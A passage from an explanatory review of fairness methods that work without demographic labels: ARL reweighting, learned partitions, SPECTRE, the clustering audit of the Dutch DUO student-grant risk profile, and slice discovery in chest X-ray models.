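The score depends only on a person's features and label, so two people who match on both always get the same weight, and people who nearly match usually get similar ones. The adversary can therefore raise the weight of one odd record only by raising the weight of similar records too. A more complex adversary can pick out finer groups but may also fit outliers. Lahoti and colleagues got their best results with a linear adversary, which adds up a contribution from each feature and from the label.

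### Better scores for Black women, and where they came from

Lahoti and colleagues tested ARL on three datasets: Adult (whether someone earns over $50,000), LSAC (whether a law student passes the bar exam) and COMPAS (whether police rearrest a defendant within two years). They trained the model without race and sex, then used them to score it separately for white men, white women, Black men and Black women. They measured AUC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen person with a positive label above a randomly chosen person with a negative one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

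They also checked whether protected groups were identifiable, by training a linear model to predict race and sex from the features and label:

| Dataset | AUC for the smallest group, ordinary training | AUC for the smallest group, ARL | Accuracy in predicting race | Accuracy in predicting sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.875 | 0.942 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| LSAC | 0.824 | 0.832 | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| COMPAS | 0.774 | 0.785 | 0.61 | 0.78 |

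Lahoti and colleagues concluded that the groups were identifiable in Adult and LSAC but less so in COMPAS, which matched the pattern of improvements. The accuracies alone are not enough to support this conclusion. If 90% of the people in a dataset are white, a program that always guesses "white" is right 90% of the time without telling the groups apart. The paper's supplement gives the size of each dataset and names its groups but not each group's share, so readers can't tell how far 0.90 or 0.94 exceeds what always guessing the largest group would achieve.

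The low accuracies are easier to interpret, because always guessing the larger of two categories is right at least half the time. The model for sex in LSAC, with an accuracy of 0.58, could therefore have beaten that guess by at most eight percentage points, and the model for race in COMPAS, at 0.61, by at most eleven. Even high accuracy for race and for sex separately would not show that a rule could pick out Black women, who are defined by both.

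The large gain on Adult is the best evidence in the paper that ARL helps a marginalised population, since the smallest group there was Black women. Yet other experiments in the same paper suggest that the gain had little to do with finding them. Lahoti and colleagues also tried weights that did use race and sex, in some cases together with the income label. One technique, inverse probability weighting, gives each person a fixed weight that is larger the rarer their group is. On Adult, the results for Black women were:

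| How the weights were set | AUC for Black women |
|---|---|
| Equal weights for everyone | 0.875 |
| Adversary with race and sex only | 0.879 |
| Fixed weights by race and sex | 0.883 |
| Adversary with race, sex and income label | 0.907 |
| Fixed weights by race, sex and income label | 0.932 |
| ARL: adversary with other features and income label | 0.942 |

Knowing exactly who was a Black woman produced almost no improvement over equal weights. The first three results differ by less than the standard deviation between runs of the ordinary model (0.024). Most of the improvement appeared only when the weights could also depend on the income label. If ARL had succeeded by finding Black women, a method that already knew who they were should have achieved much of the same improvement. On LSAC, however, an adversary with only race and sex reached 0.846 for the smallest group, compared with 0.832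 for ARL, so knowing the group may have helped there.

ARL's weights on Adult point to the same explanation. They clustered near 1 and near 4. People the model misclassified had high weights, as intended, but so did everyone who earned over $50,000, including those the model classified correctly. Only 23% of people in the data earn that much, and a model trained on the plain average learns less about the rarer label. The found group on Adult thus consisted largely of high earners and people the model had mistaken for high earners, a group that would be hard to describe as historically marginalised.

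In a further experiment, Lahoti and colleagues varied the proportion of women in the training data who earned over $50,000. When it was 10%, high-earning women had a much higher average weight than other women. As the proportion rose, the weight of high-earning women fell and that of other women rose. The weights therefore depended on how rare the label was, not on sex.

This helps to explain how Black women could benefit without the method finding them. A model that gets better at recognising high earners in general may improve most for a group in which high earners are especially scarce. Overall AUC on Adult also rose, from 0.898 to 0.907. A better score for a protected group therefore has at least three possible explanations: the method gave that group extra weight, it gave extra weight to a different group with similar needs, or it improved the model for nearly everyone. To tell these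 apart, a researcher would have to compare the weights with the group labels, for example by counting how many of the heavily weighted people were Black women. Lahoti and colleagues had the labels but did not report this count.

In the results, too, the worst-served group was not always a marginalised one. After ARL training on Adult, white men had the lowest AUC of the four groups, at 0.881, and Black women had the highest. A method that always helped the group with the lowest AUC would have helped white men next. On COMPAS, the AUC of the worst-served group fell from 0.674 to 0.658, while that of the smallest group rose slightly.

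### Wrong labels

Lahoti and colleagues tested their argument about noise by flipping the income labels of a random share of people in the Adult training data, then measuring AUC for women on records with unaltered labels. They set α, DRO's minimum group size, to 0.2 of the data. DRO and ARL performed almost equally well while fewer than 20% of the labels were wrong. Above 20%, DRO became substantially worse because the mislabelled records alone could fill a group of the minimum size. ARL's performance also declined as noise increased, but less than DRO's, since neither method can distinguish a model's error from a wrong label.

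They suspected that noise also explained the results on COMPAS, where DRO reduced overall AUC from 0.748 to 0.619 and ARL left it nearly unchanged. This is plausible, because rearrest is an imperfect record of who reoffends, but they did not test it on that dataset.

Random reversals are also the kind of noise that ARL resists best, but errors in real records often follow a pattern. If police patrol one district heavily, more of its residents will have arrests on file for behaviour that goes unrecorded elsewhere. A rule based on district can identify these residents, so ARL could give them extra weight and train the model to reproduce their labels more closely. The found group would then match a marginalised population quite well, but the extra weight might leave its members worse off.

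### Learned partitions and gradient graphs

Newer methods change how the groups form, and two from 2025 include some evidence about who belongs to them. Cai, Khalili and Zhang (2025), in *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm*, divide people into groups and train a separate classifier for each. One model, the group classifier, assigns people to groups on the basis of their recorded features, and it learns at the same time as the classifiers for the groups. The goal is a division that meets two conditions, where R_k(h) is the error rate of classifier h on group k:

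- *Rationality:* R_k(h_k) ≤ R_k(h₀). Each group's own classifier is at least as accurate for it as a single classifier trained on everyone, h₀.
- *Envy-freeness:* R_k(h_k) ≤ R_k(h_j). No group would get more accurate predictions from another group's classifier.

These groups are sets of people for whom different prediction rules work well, not the worst-served people. Their sizes are also partly the designers' choice. Without a constraint, the group classifier tended to put most people in one group, so Cai and colleagues added a penalty for unequal group sizes. A minority of 5% is unlikely to emerge as its own group when the method divides people roughly in half.

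Cai and colleagues examined who was in each group on one dataset, COMPAS. They divided the defendants into two groups and charted each group's make-up by race (white or non-white), sex and age. One group had a markedly higher proportion of non-white men under 45, and the other had more non-white women aged 25 to 45. The clearest contrast was therefore between non-white men and non-white women, so neither group corresponds to a race. The chart shows the proportions of each subgroup but no single measure of overlap.

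They then tested whether this description captured what the method had learned. They put all non-white men under 45 in one group and all non-white women aged 25 to 45 in the other, and distributed everyone else at random. Separate classifiers for these hand-made groups were 62.5% accurate, compared with 62.0% for a division by race alone and 64.7% for the learned groups. The 0.5-point gap between the hand-made groups and the division by race is smaller than the variation between runs (about 1.5 points). In another of the paper's comparisons, a single classifier for everyone reached 63.8%. The demographic description accounts for little of the learned division's advantage, which must depend mostly on other features.

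*Fairness without Demographics through Learning Graph of Gradients* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) keeps ARL's adversary but changes what makes two people similar. The method multiplies the model's internal representation of a person by the size of its error on that person. The result is closely related to the gradient, which is the adjustment to the model's parameters that would reduce that error. The method then links each person to those with the most similar results and calculates the person's weight from the whole neighbourhood, so a mislabelled record with ordinary neighbours gets a more ordinary weight. When Luo and colleagues falsified 10% of the labels, their method lost less accuracy for the worst-served group than its competitors did, and some competitors did worse than ordinary training.

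Luo and colleagues argue that gradients reveal demographic groups better than features do, because gradients also contain the model's errors. Their proof assumes that errors still vary with group membership among people with the same features. This may be true of many models, but whether errors track group membership is much of what is in dispute. Their direct evidence is a pair of plots of patients in MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records, coloured by race. The races are almost completely mixed when plotted by features, while Hispanic patients, the smallest group shown, lie closer together when plotted by gradients. Luo and colleagues give no measure of overlap. The plots also don't show the weights, so they can't establish whether Hispanic patients received more weight.

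The rest of their evidence is final scores, some of which are hard to connect to any population. In an insurance-claims dataset from BNP Paribas Cardif, they used a statistical test to choose four columns as protected attributes. The column names (v22, v56, v79 and v113) don't show whether the data is demographic. On COMPAS, AUC for the worst-served group rose from 41.1% to 44.9%, still below the 50% expected from guessing, while overall AUC fell from 64.3% to 57.2%.

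### SPECTRE and the limits of reweighting

Barrainkua and colleagues argue that reweighting is itself the problem. DRO and ARL can only change how much existing records count, so their worst case may consist of a few strange ones. Their own method, SPECTRE, describes the data by a set of averages and considers every distribution whose averages are close enough to the observed ones:

|E_p[Φ] − E_data[Φ]| ≤ λ

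Φ is a list of features computed from each record, and λ, which was a weight in ARL, here is the permitted difference for each feature. The features are waves of various frequencies. Low frequencies capture broad patterns in the data, and high ones capture fine detail, much of it noise. SPECTRE tunes the range of frequencies and the size of λ on separate validation data, without demographic labels, aiming for a worst case that is demanding but still resembles the real population.

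Barrainkua and colleagues compared methods for predicting employment and income on US census survey data from 20 states. SPECTRE had the highest average accuracy for the worst-served racial group and the least variation between states, even compared with methods that used race in training. For the most vulnerable groups, it improved on XGBoost, the most accurate model overall, by up to 20–40%, while losing 1–4% of overall accuracy. They describe this benefit as indirect, because SPECTRE "does not explicitly target demographic groups" but may help people in the regions of the data where it performs better.

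On COMPAS, no method that ignored race beat logistic regression's 59.5% for the worst-served racial group. The best version of SPECTRE reached 59.0%, and three methods that knew everyone's race did no better than 59.5%. To find out why, Barrainkua and colleagues trained a separate model on each racial group, and most of these models still predicted rearrest poorly. Extra weight can help people if the model was fitted mostly to others, but it can't add information missing from the records. A persistently high loss may therefore mark the people whose records are least informative, whether or not they are marginalised.

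Results on the German Credit data show how much a final score depends on the evaluator's group labels. When Barrainkua and colleagues grouped applicants by a variable that combines sex and marital status, ARL came within about one percentage point of SPECTRE on accuracy for the worst-served group. When they also split the groups by age, ARL's accuracy on this measure dropped by roughly 20–30%, while SPECTRE kept the highest accuracy. Both evaluations covered the same kind of training, so an evaluator with only the coarser labels would have missed the difference.

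These comparisons use final scores, so they do not show which people SPECTRE's worst case emphasises. The paper also gives a way to calculate the best and worst error rates a particular group could have under any permitted distribution, and to find the distributions that would produce them. This calculation requires a group named in advance and demographic labels for at least part of the data.

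## Clustering people to detect bias: the audit of Dutch student grants

Clustering shows who belongs to each group, which reweighting usually doesn't. Anyone with suitable outside data can then count how many members of a cluster come from a marginalised population. Holstege and colleagues did this for a risk profile that DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, used from 2012 to 2023 to decide whose grants to check. Earlier investigations had already found that these checks discriminated indirectly against students with a migration background, so the researchers could compare their clusters with that finding.

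### How the clusters form

The method they used, hierarchical bias-aware clustering (HBAC), comes from Joanna Misztal-Radecka and Bipin Indurkhya, who developed it in 2021 to find users whom recommendation systems treat badly. K-means produces all its clusters at once. HBAC divides people step by step and uses a bias metric to decide which cluster to divide next. The analyst supplies a table of people's features, each person's value on the bias metric, a minimum cluster size and a maximum number of rounds. The algorithm then works as follows:

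1. Put everyone in one cluster.
2. Among the clusters not yet tried, choose the one in which the bias metric varies most, as measured by its standard deviation.
3. Split that cluster in two by k-means or k-modes, using people's features.
4. Keep the split if both parts reach the minimum size and at least one part has an average on the metric as high as that of the whole. Otherwise, leave the cluster intact.
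5. Return to step 2 until the rounds run out or no untried cluster remains.

K-modes is a version of k-means for categorical data such as type of education. The centre of a cluster is the most common value of each feature, and a person's distance from the centre is the number of features on which the person differs from it.

The second condition in step 4 has no effect, so only the minimum size can block a split. A cluster's average always lies between the averages of its two parts, which means at least one part must match or exceed it.

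For a yes-or-no metric, such as whether a decision was wrong, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of people with a "yes". It is largest when p is one half and zero when everyone has the same value. The algorithm therefore tries to split mixed clusters first and uniform ones last. If rounds remain, it splits even a cluster where every decision was wrong, as long as both parts reach the minimum size.

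In the earlier example of twelve loan applicants, suppose the minimum cluster size is four and the first split separates cluster A, with three wrong decisions out of four, from the other eight applicants, with one wrong decision. The standard deviation is higher in A (0.43) than among the eight (0.33), so the algorithm tries to split A next. It can't divide four people into two groups of four, so A stays whole. It then splits the eight into B and C and stops, because every remaining cluster is too small to divide.

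Misztal-Radecka and Indurkhya did not specify how to assign people who were not in the original data to clusters. Holstege and colleagues assign each new person to the cluster with the nearest centre, so they can test the clusters on people whose data was not used to form them.

### Choices that decide which groups can appear

In this version of HBAC, the bias metric determines only which cluster the algorithm tries to split next. The algorithm groups people by their features, so two people with identical features always share a cluster. DUO's profile sorted students into four types of education, five age bands and eight bands of known distance from their parents, which makes 160 possible combinations. If 30% of the students with one combination have a non-European background, no clustering on these features can separate them from the other 70%.

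The City of Amsterdam tried a different version for auditing its own algorithms, in which the model's errors are an additional feature. The errors then influence how the algorithm separates clusters, but the analyst must decide how much weight to give them. With too much weight, a cluster may contain people who share nothing except that the model got them wrong. Of the splitting methods the city's researchers tested, K-means found the most biased clusters in their real datasets, while DBSCAN, which looks for regions where records are dense, did so in synthetic data.

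One of their charts shows a badly served cluster with more African-American people than the other clusters. Ethnicity was among the charted features, so the match may partly reflect clustering on ethnicity. The chart is therefore weak evidence of what the method would find without ethnicity data.

The algorithm's measure of difference also determines which students count as similar. Holstege and colleagues treated DUO's distance bands as unordered categories, so the algorithm counted a student living 1–2 km from home as equally different from one living 2–5 km away and one living more than 50 km away.

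Some populations may be too small to form a cluster. For the 2014 data, the researchers tried minimum cluster sizes of 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 students and chose the one that gave the best-separated clusters. They clustered about 171,700 students, so even the lowest minimum ruled out any cluster with less than about 3% of them.

Holstege and colleagues measured bias by the share of students whom the profile rated high risk, which corresponds to demographic parity. They could not use the profile's error rate for the whole population, because they knew whether a student was entitled to the grant for only 3,179 students whom DUO had reviewed manually. The clusters therefore show which students the profile was more likely to rate high risk, whether or not the rating was correct.

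### Why the clusters need fresh data

As with the twelve applicants, the worst of several clusters can look bad partly by chance, and an ordinary significance test on the same people doesn't account for the search that found that cluster. Sample splitting addresses this by forming clusters on one part of the data and comparing them on another. If a cluster looked bad only by chance, there is no reason to expect similar people in the second part to show the same pattern.

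Holstege and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 1,000 artificial people, two features and five underlying groups, which they ran 1,000 times. In one scenario, the bias metric had the same average in every group, so any bias the method reported was a false alarm. The clusters still differed substantially on the data used for clustering, but these differences disappeared on the data held back for testing. In a second scenario, where average bias rose from group to group, the differences still showed up on the held-back data, though slightly less reliably.

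Even with sample splitting, testing many clusters raises the chance of a false alarm. A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in twenty when there is no difference, so five independent tests give at least one about 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵). The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of the five would be tested at the 1% level. In the simulation, the uncorrected tests gave false alarms far more than 5% of the time. The correction brought the rate down to no more than 5%, but also reduced the chance of detecting real differences.

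Holstege and colleagues found that results can also mislead when the metric is the model's prediction. They trained a model on outcomes that were equally common in every group, and its predictions still differed between clusters because they depended on the features. These differences were often significant under a standard test. A permutation test avoids this by shuffling the true outcomes among people many times and checking whether the real gap is larger than the gaps that appear after shuffling. The researchers say the choice between the two tests depends on whether the auditor cares about differences that would appear even if the features had no connection with the outcome.

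The audit compared DUO's ratings across clusters using a standard chi-squared test on a held-back 20% of students. Because the profile was built from the same features as the clusters, a significant gap between clusters was almost guaranteed. The test rules out chance as the explanation for the gap, but it doesn't show whether treating the clusters differently was justified.

### DUO's risk profile and what followed

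Dutch students receive a larger basic grant if they live away from their parents. The difference is now €2,300 a year, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Students discriminated against by DUO to receive compensation*, and some students claim the larger grant while still living at home. DUO used a simple formula to decide whom to suspect:

risk score = R₁ × (R₂ + R₃)

R₁ depended on education and was 1.2 for the lower levels of vocational education, 1.1 for the higher levels, 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. R₂ depended on age and distance from the parents' address, and ranged from 120 for students aged 15–18 who shared their parents' postcode to 5 for those aged 25 or over who lived more than 50 km away. R₃ was an adjustment for some older students, based on their age when they registered at a separate address.

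A score of 60 or more meant high risk. For a student aged 19 or 20 who lived 5–10 km from home, R₂ was 65. With no adjustment, this student scored 78 at the lowest vocational level and 52 at university, so the type of education alone decided whether the student was high risk.

DUO staff used the risk categories to choose students for investigation, which could include a home visit. In June 2023, Dutch journalists reported that lawyers had represented 376 students accused of misusing the grant, of whom 367 (97.6%) had a migration background. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-governmental organisation, recounts these figures in its first report on the case, which DUO commissioned. The percentage covers only students who had a lawyer, so it may differ from the share among everyone DUO checked.

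The government also commissioned the consultancy PwC, which found it likely that applicants in neighbourhoods with many residents of migrant origin had faced more checks than the risk profile would predict. In its response, *Kabinetsreactie onderzoek naar controleproces uitwonendenbeurs*, the education ministry concluded that indirect discrimination had occurred but found no evidence of direct discrimination. Indirect discrimination means that an apparently neutral practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. EU law permits such a practice if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The government apologised in spring 2024.

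DUO did not collect data on students' origins, so Algorithm Audit could not measure the disparity directly until Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, supplied group totals in May 2024. Algorithm Audit's *Bias analysis indirect discrimination in control process Dutch Executive Agency for Education* reports that the profile gave higher scores to students with a non-European background because more of them were in vocational education and lived near their parents. Manual selection by DUO staff then increased the disparity. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) reported that even among students with low risk scores, those of non-European descent received more visits.

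The checks also found more improper grants among these students. Algorithm Audit attributes this mainly to the extra inspections.

In October 2024, a Dutch court ruled that DUO could not use evidence from a selection process that discriminated indirectly. The following month, the government decided to reverse all the financial penalties that resulted from the risk-based checks. This was expected to cost €61 million and affect about 10,000 current and former students. DUO began repaying them in September 2025.

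The state will also offer compensation for harm. In a letter to parliament in April 2026, *Studiefinanciering* (2026), the education minister accepted that the state was liable. It will offer about 10,000 people who were fined or had to repay grants either €2,000 plus interest or an individual assessment. It will offer €500 to about 12,000 people who had a visit but no penalty. Up to 4,000 more received visits in pilot schemes between 2009 and 2012 and must come forward themselves. The ministry expects the scheme to cost €80 million, about half of it for administration, and to finish in 2030. Some of the money will go to students who did live at home, because the state obtained the evidence against them unlawfully.

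Since June 2023, DUO has selected students for checks at random. The ministry's June 2026 progress report, *Stand van de Uitvoering*, describes plans for a new risk-based model that would be effective without discriminating. Researchers need clean, reliable data on past checks to validate any new model, but such data is scarce. A state commission has advised the government to stop using data-driven profiling in public services altogether, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission*.

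### Three clusters of students

Holstege and colleagues focused on 2014 because it was the last year in which students at every level of education received the grant. They left out 34,050 students whom the profile had not rated, for example because the distance to their parents was unknown. HBAC divided the remaining 214,599 into three clusters.

Cluster 1 consisted entirely of university students, who typically lived far from their parents. Cluster 2 had more students in higher professional education and no distinctive age pattern. Students in cluster 3 were more often in vocational education, lived closer to their parents and were more likely to be aged 15–18 or 25–50 than students overall.

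The researchers had no record of any individual student's origin, so they estimated the percentage of students with a non-European background in each cluster. They took the percentage for each combination of education, age and distance from Statistics Netherlands figures, then averaged these across the cluster, weighting each combination by its number of students. The estimate should be close because all students with the same combination belong to the same cluster, although Statistics Netherlands rounds its counts to the nearest ten and withholds results for groups smaller than ten.

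The last two columns below follow from the published cluster sizes and percentages:

| Cluster | Students | Rated high risk | Non-European background | Estimated number with that background | Share of all such students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56,354 | 3% | 10% | 5,600 | 14% |
| 2 | 123,203 | 19% | 17% | 20,900 | 51% |
| 3 | 35,042 | 50% | 41% | 14,400 | 35% |
| All | 214,599 | 20% | 19% | 40,900 | 100% |

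Among the 42,920 students held back for testing, 49.5% of those in cluster 3 were high risk, compared with 14.0% of everyone else, a gap far too large to be due to chance. Cluster 2 also differed significantly from the rest, but by only two percentage points. With so many students, even a small difference is statistically significant, so significance is a poor guide to which differences matter.

### How closely cluster 3 matches the population

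Three numbers describe the correspondence between cluster 3 and students with a non-European background:

- *Precision*, the share of the cluster that belongs to the population, is 41%.
- *Recall*, the share of the population that lies in the cluster, is about 35% (14,400 out of 40,900).
- *Lift*, which is precision divided by the population's overall share, is about 2.1 (41% divided by 19%).

Students with a non-European background were therefore about twice as common in the flagged cluster as among students overall. However, most students in the cluster (about 20,700) did not have such a background, and most students with one (about 26,600) were outside the cluster. More students with a non-European background were in cluster 2 than in the flagged cluster, and students in cluster 2 were classed as high risk less often than the rest.

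Indirect discrimination requires disproportionate disadvantage, but the protected group need not be a majority of those affected. Holstege and colleagues cite a case in which the EU's Court of Justice found that pension rules based on part-time work discriminated indirectly against women, who made up more than 80% of part-time workers in Spain. If women were half of all workers, the lift for part-time workers would be at most 2, slightly below that of cluster 3, although their precision was about twice as high. A court can therefore reach the same conclusion about groups with very different precision. An auditor still couldn't use cluster 3 as a substitute for students of non-European origin, because most students in the cluster are not of non-European origin and most students of non-European origin are outside it.

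The difference between clusters also doesn't measure the difference between populations. If origin made no difference to a student's chance of a high-risk rating within each cluster, the figures in the table would give a high-risk rate of about 28% for students with a non-European background and 18% for everyone else. This 10-percentage-point gap is much smaller than the 35-point gap between cluster 3 and the rest. The true gap depends on which students in each cluster were rated high risk, which the cluster percentages don't show. In cluster 3, half the students were rated high risk and 41% had a non-European background, but these could be largely different students.

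The profile gave younger students higher risk scores, but students aged 23 or over were more likely to have a non-European background. Cluster 3 contained a disproportionate number of both the youngest and the oldest students, so some of its overlap with the non-European population may come from older students whose age lowered their risk scores.

Statistics Netherlands counted students as having a non-European migration background if they or at least one of their parents was born outside Europe. This definition leaves out a Dutch-born student with Dutch-born parents and Moroccan grandparents, even if inspectors or neighbours see that student as Moroccan. It includes a student with a white parent born in Canada. The 41% figure therefore doesn't measure how many students in cluster 3 other people would see as belonging to an ethnic minority.

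Cluster 3, which consists of vocational students living near home, could plausibly overlap more with students from poorer families than with students of non-European origin. Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* (2024) argues that DUO's system discriminated by socio-economic status as well as race. The audit didn't compare the cluster with family income, so it is unknown which group the cluster matches better.

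### A similar result in 2019, with a different cluster

Holstege and colleagues repeated the analysis on 38,976 students from 2019. By then the government had stopped giving the grant to new students in higher professional and university education, so most recipients were in vocational education. The algorithm found two clusters. In the flagged one, 46% of students were high risk, compared with 17% in the other, and an estimated 36% had a non-European background, compared with 14%.

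The researchers describe these results as broadly in line with those for 2014, and the direction is indeed the same. But the flagged cluster was a different kind of group. It contained about 74% of the students in the held-back data, compared with cluster 3's 16% of all students in 2014. If that proportion held throughout the dataset, correspondence in the two years looked like this:

| Measure | 2014 | 2019 |
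|---|---|---|
| Share of students in the flagged cluster | 16% | 74% |
| Precision | 41% | 36% |
| Recall | 35% | 88% |
| Lift | 2.1 | 1.2 |

The flagged cluster contained 74% of students, so a random group of the same size would be expected to include 74% of those with a non-European background, compared with the cluster's recall of 88%. Membership of the cluster was a weak indicator of a student's origin in 2019, since 96% of the cluster was in vocational education and so were most recipients. The result depended on who was eligible for the grant as well as on how the profile treated them.

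### Why this was a favourable test

The clusters used the same three features as the risk profile, and the bias metric was the profile's own rating, so HBAC's inputs contained exactly the information needed to describe the profile's scoring rule. Anyone with DUO's scoring table could have seen that vocational students living near their parents received high scores. The clustering added a summary of how these scores were distributed among real students. An auditor of a more complex model would have no such table and might not have all the features that influenced the model's decisions.

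In the later stages of DUO's process, PwC found a pattern by neighbourhood, and Algorithm Audit found that manual selection made the disparity worse. The clustering could not have revealed either finding, because neighbourhood was not among its three features and its metric covered only the profile's rating, before staff chose whom to visit.

The features were also good proxies for a non-European background. Students with this background were overrepresented both in vocational education and among those living within 10 km of their parents. They made up 19% of the students, enough to influence a large cluster. A group that made up only 2%, or was spread evenly across education types and distances, would have been much harder to find.

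The clustering study also had the advantage of coming after Algorithm Audit had completed its audit with origin data. Four of the study's seven authors were affiliated with the organisation. The clustering used no origin data, but the researchers knew which disparity they hoped to recover when they chose the metric and interpreted the clusters. It is sensible to begin validating a method in such good conditions, because failure would have been a serious warning. However, success there is weaker evidence that the method would work on a system for which nobody knows the answer.

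The comparison was possible only because Statistics Netherlands could supply figures on students' origins. Without them, the audit would have identified only a cluster of vocational students who lived near home and had a 50% chance of being rated high risk.

### A starting point for human judgement

Holstege and colleagues accept that the tool alone can't establish unlawful discrimination and that experts must assess its results in context. They also acknowledge that, with only group totals, they couldn't analyse precisely how ratings, clusters and origin were related. They present the comparison with origin data as a check on the clustering method, and they don't intend the method to replace an audit that uses demographic data where such data exists.

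They argue that the tool helps organisations without demographic data investigate possible bias. If a cluster has particular characteristics, such as vocational education and a short distance from home, people who know the country can ask which populations share them, then look for outside data and consider whether the system has a good reason to treat these people differently. Algorithm Audit has released the tool as free software, with a web version for people who don't program.

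The organisation itself includes human review when it uses the tool. The OECD catalogue entry *Unsupervised bias detection tool* explains that a statistical disparity doesn't by itself establish unfair treatment. In an earlier case, six experts from different disciplines reviewed the tool's findings about a classifier meant to detect disinformation on Twitter.

DUO could have used the method in the same way. Had it clustered its 2014 ratings at the time, it would have found that vocational students living near their parents attracted far more suspicion than others. The result would not have shown students' origin, but it would have given officials a reason to ask Statistics Netherlands for the figures they requested only nine years later, after the journalists' investigation.

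## Clusters in medical images: patients' demographics or the way the picture was taken

The clustering of DUO's students used three named features, so anyone could see what the students in a cluster had in common. A chest X-ray has no named features, only a grid of grey values. Researchers nevertheless cluster medical images to find patients for whom a diagnostic model works badly, and they often call such a cluster a slice. A clustering algorithm doesn't necessarily group images by patients' demographics, even though the images can reveal them. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* reports that models were very good at detecting race from chest X-rays, while body-mass index alone predicted race little better than guessing (AUC 0.55).

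### How slice discovery forms its groups

A trained model can turn each picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that pictures the model treats as similar have similar numbers. Krishnakumar, Prabhu and colleagues (2021), in *UDIS*, clustered the embeddings of faces and everyday scenes and kept the clusters where accuracy was below two-thirds of overall accuracy. Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, list eight earlier methods, including bias-aware hierarchical clustering, the approach used in the Dutch audit. Most of these methods embed the images, cluster the embeddings, and rank the clusters by the model's performance. Some also compress the embeddings before clustering.

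Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, used a simplified version of a method called Domino:

1. CLIP, a general-purpose model of images and text, produces an embedding of each X-ray, which the researchers compress.
2. The diagnostic model under audit makes a prediction for each X-ray.
3. A Gaussian mixture model treats the data as a set number of overlapping clouds. It estimates the centre, spread and size of each, and the probability that each image belongs to each cloud.
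4. The researchers assign new images to these clusters and compare the diagnostic model's performance between them.

Race, sex, age and the correct diagnosis play no part in forming the clusters, but the model's own prediction does. The fit of image i to cluster j is

P(cluster j) × P(embedding i | cluster j) × P(prediction i | cluster j)^γ

where γ sets how much the prediction counts. In an earlier paper on the same method, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, chose a γ of 10 for chest X-rays. If an image's prediction is twice as typical of one cluster as of another, this multiplies the odds in favour of the first cluster by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The clusters therefore depend heavily on what the model predicted, as well as on what the picture looks like.

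Researchers can test such a method by planting a group for it to find. The 2026 study added bright vertical lines and a hospital tag to X-rays, more often when the patient was ill, and the clusters separated all four combinations of the two marks. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, set a harder test by training models to fail on X-rays with a medical device, or on a particular view. The failing group made up 20% of the test images. When the method used images alone, 57–67% of the ten top-ranked images in its best slice belonged to that group. When wrong labels caused the failure, the slice was no purer than the full set of misclassified images. These planted groups all had a visible mark, which a population defined by ethnicity may not have.

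### Fifteen groups of chest X-rays

The 2026 study used 223,228 chest X-rays from CheXpertPlus, a dataset with unusually full records of patients and of how each picture was taken. The model had to detect cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. The researchers fixed the number of clusters at 15 and compared the clusters on 22,281 held-back images. Accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across clusters, and from 0.80 to 0.94 across groups defined by recorded facts such as race, sex, type of X-ray and other diseases.

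In the table below, sensitivity is the share of enlarged hearts that the model detected, and specificity is the share of other X-rays that it correctly cleared.

| Group | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All test images | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.94 |
| Cluster A5: positive predictions | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Cluster A10: positive predictions, PA projection, pacemaker, Pacific Islander | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
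| Cluster A8: support devices, interpreter needed | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.96 |
| Black patients | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| White patients | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.94 |

The lowest accuracy, in A5, is less alarming than it looks. The model predicted an enlarged heart for nearly everyone in that cluster, so its accuracy there is roughly the share of those predictions that were right. That share is about the same as in the whole test set, where the published rates imply that a little under 60% of positive predictions were right. The clustering had grouped images for which the model gave the same answer, and the researchers found no recorded characteristic that explained the group. Accuracy in the other clusters ranged from 0.76 to 0.92, a spread barely wider than that between the recorded groups.

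The clusters were most strongly associated with how the picture was taken: frontal or side view, the direction of the beam, and devices such as tubes. In a posteroanterior (PA) X-ray, the patient stands and the beam passes from back to front. In an anteroposterior (AP) X-ray, it passes from front to back, often because the patient is too ill to stand. *Optimising Chest X-Rays for Image Analysis by Identifying and Removing Confounding Factors* (2022) explains that an AP X-ray exaggerates the size of the heart and that a PA X-ray suggests a healthier patient. The direction of the beam is therefore also related to the patient's health.

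Pacific Islander was the only ethnicity with a significant association, and only with A10. Yet among the groups defined by recorded facts, Bissoto and colleagues found the largest disparity for Black patients. The model wrongly flagged 11% of their X-rays that showed no enlarged heart, compared with 6% overall, but it also detected more of their enlarged hearts. An auditor with only the 15 clusters would not have seen this difference.

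The absence of Black patients from the results depends partly on a threshold. The researchers charted an association only if it was statistically significant and had an effect size of at least 0.3. For a comparison of two proportions, they used Cohen's h:

h = 2·arcsin(√p₁) − 2·arcsin(√p₂)

Here p₁ is the population's share of the cluster and p₂ its share of the remaining images. Black patients made up 5.2% of the test images, so their share of a small cluster would have had to reach about 14% to appear on the chart. A cluster with twice as many Black patients as expected, roughly the lift of the flagged Dutch cluster in 2014, would not have appeared. The results therefore rule out a strong concentration of Black patients in any cluster, but not a moderate one.

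The same threshold makes the Pacific Islander result less impressive. If Pacific Islanders made up 1% of the other images, a 6% share of A10 would have met the threshold. A10's margin of error suggests that it contained little more than 200 images, so 6% would be about 13 X-rays, which could have come from a few patients with repeated scans. A10's other features included pacemakers. When the researchers retrained the model to do better on A10, its balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) on pacemaker cases rose from 70.0% to 73.2%, but they did not report the effect on Pacific Islander patients.

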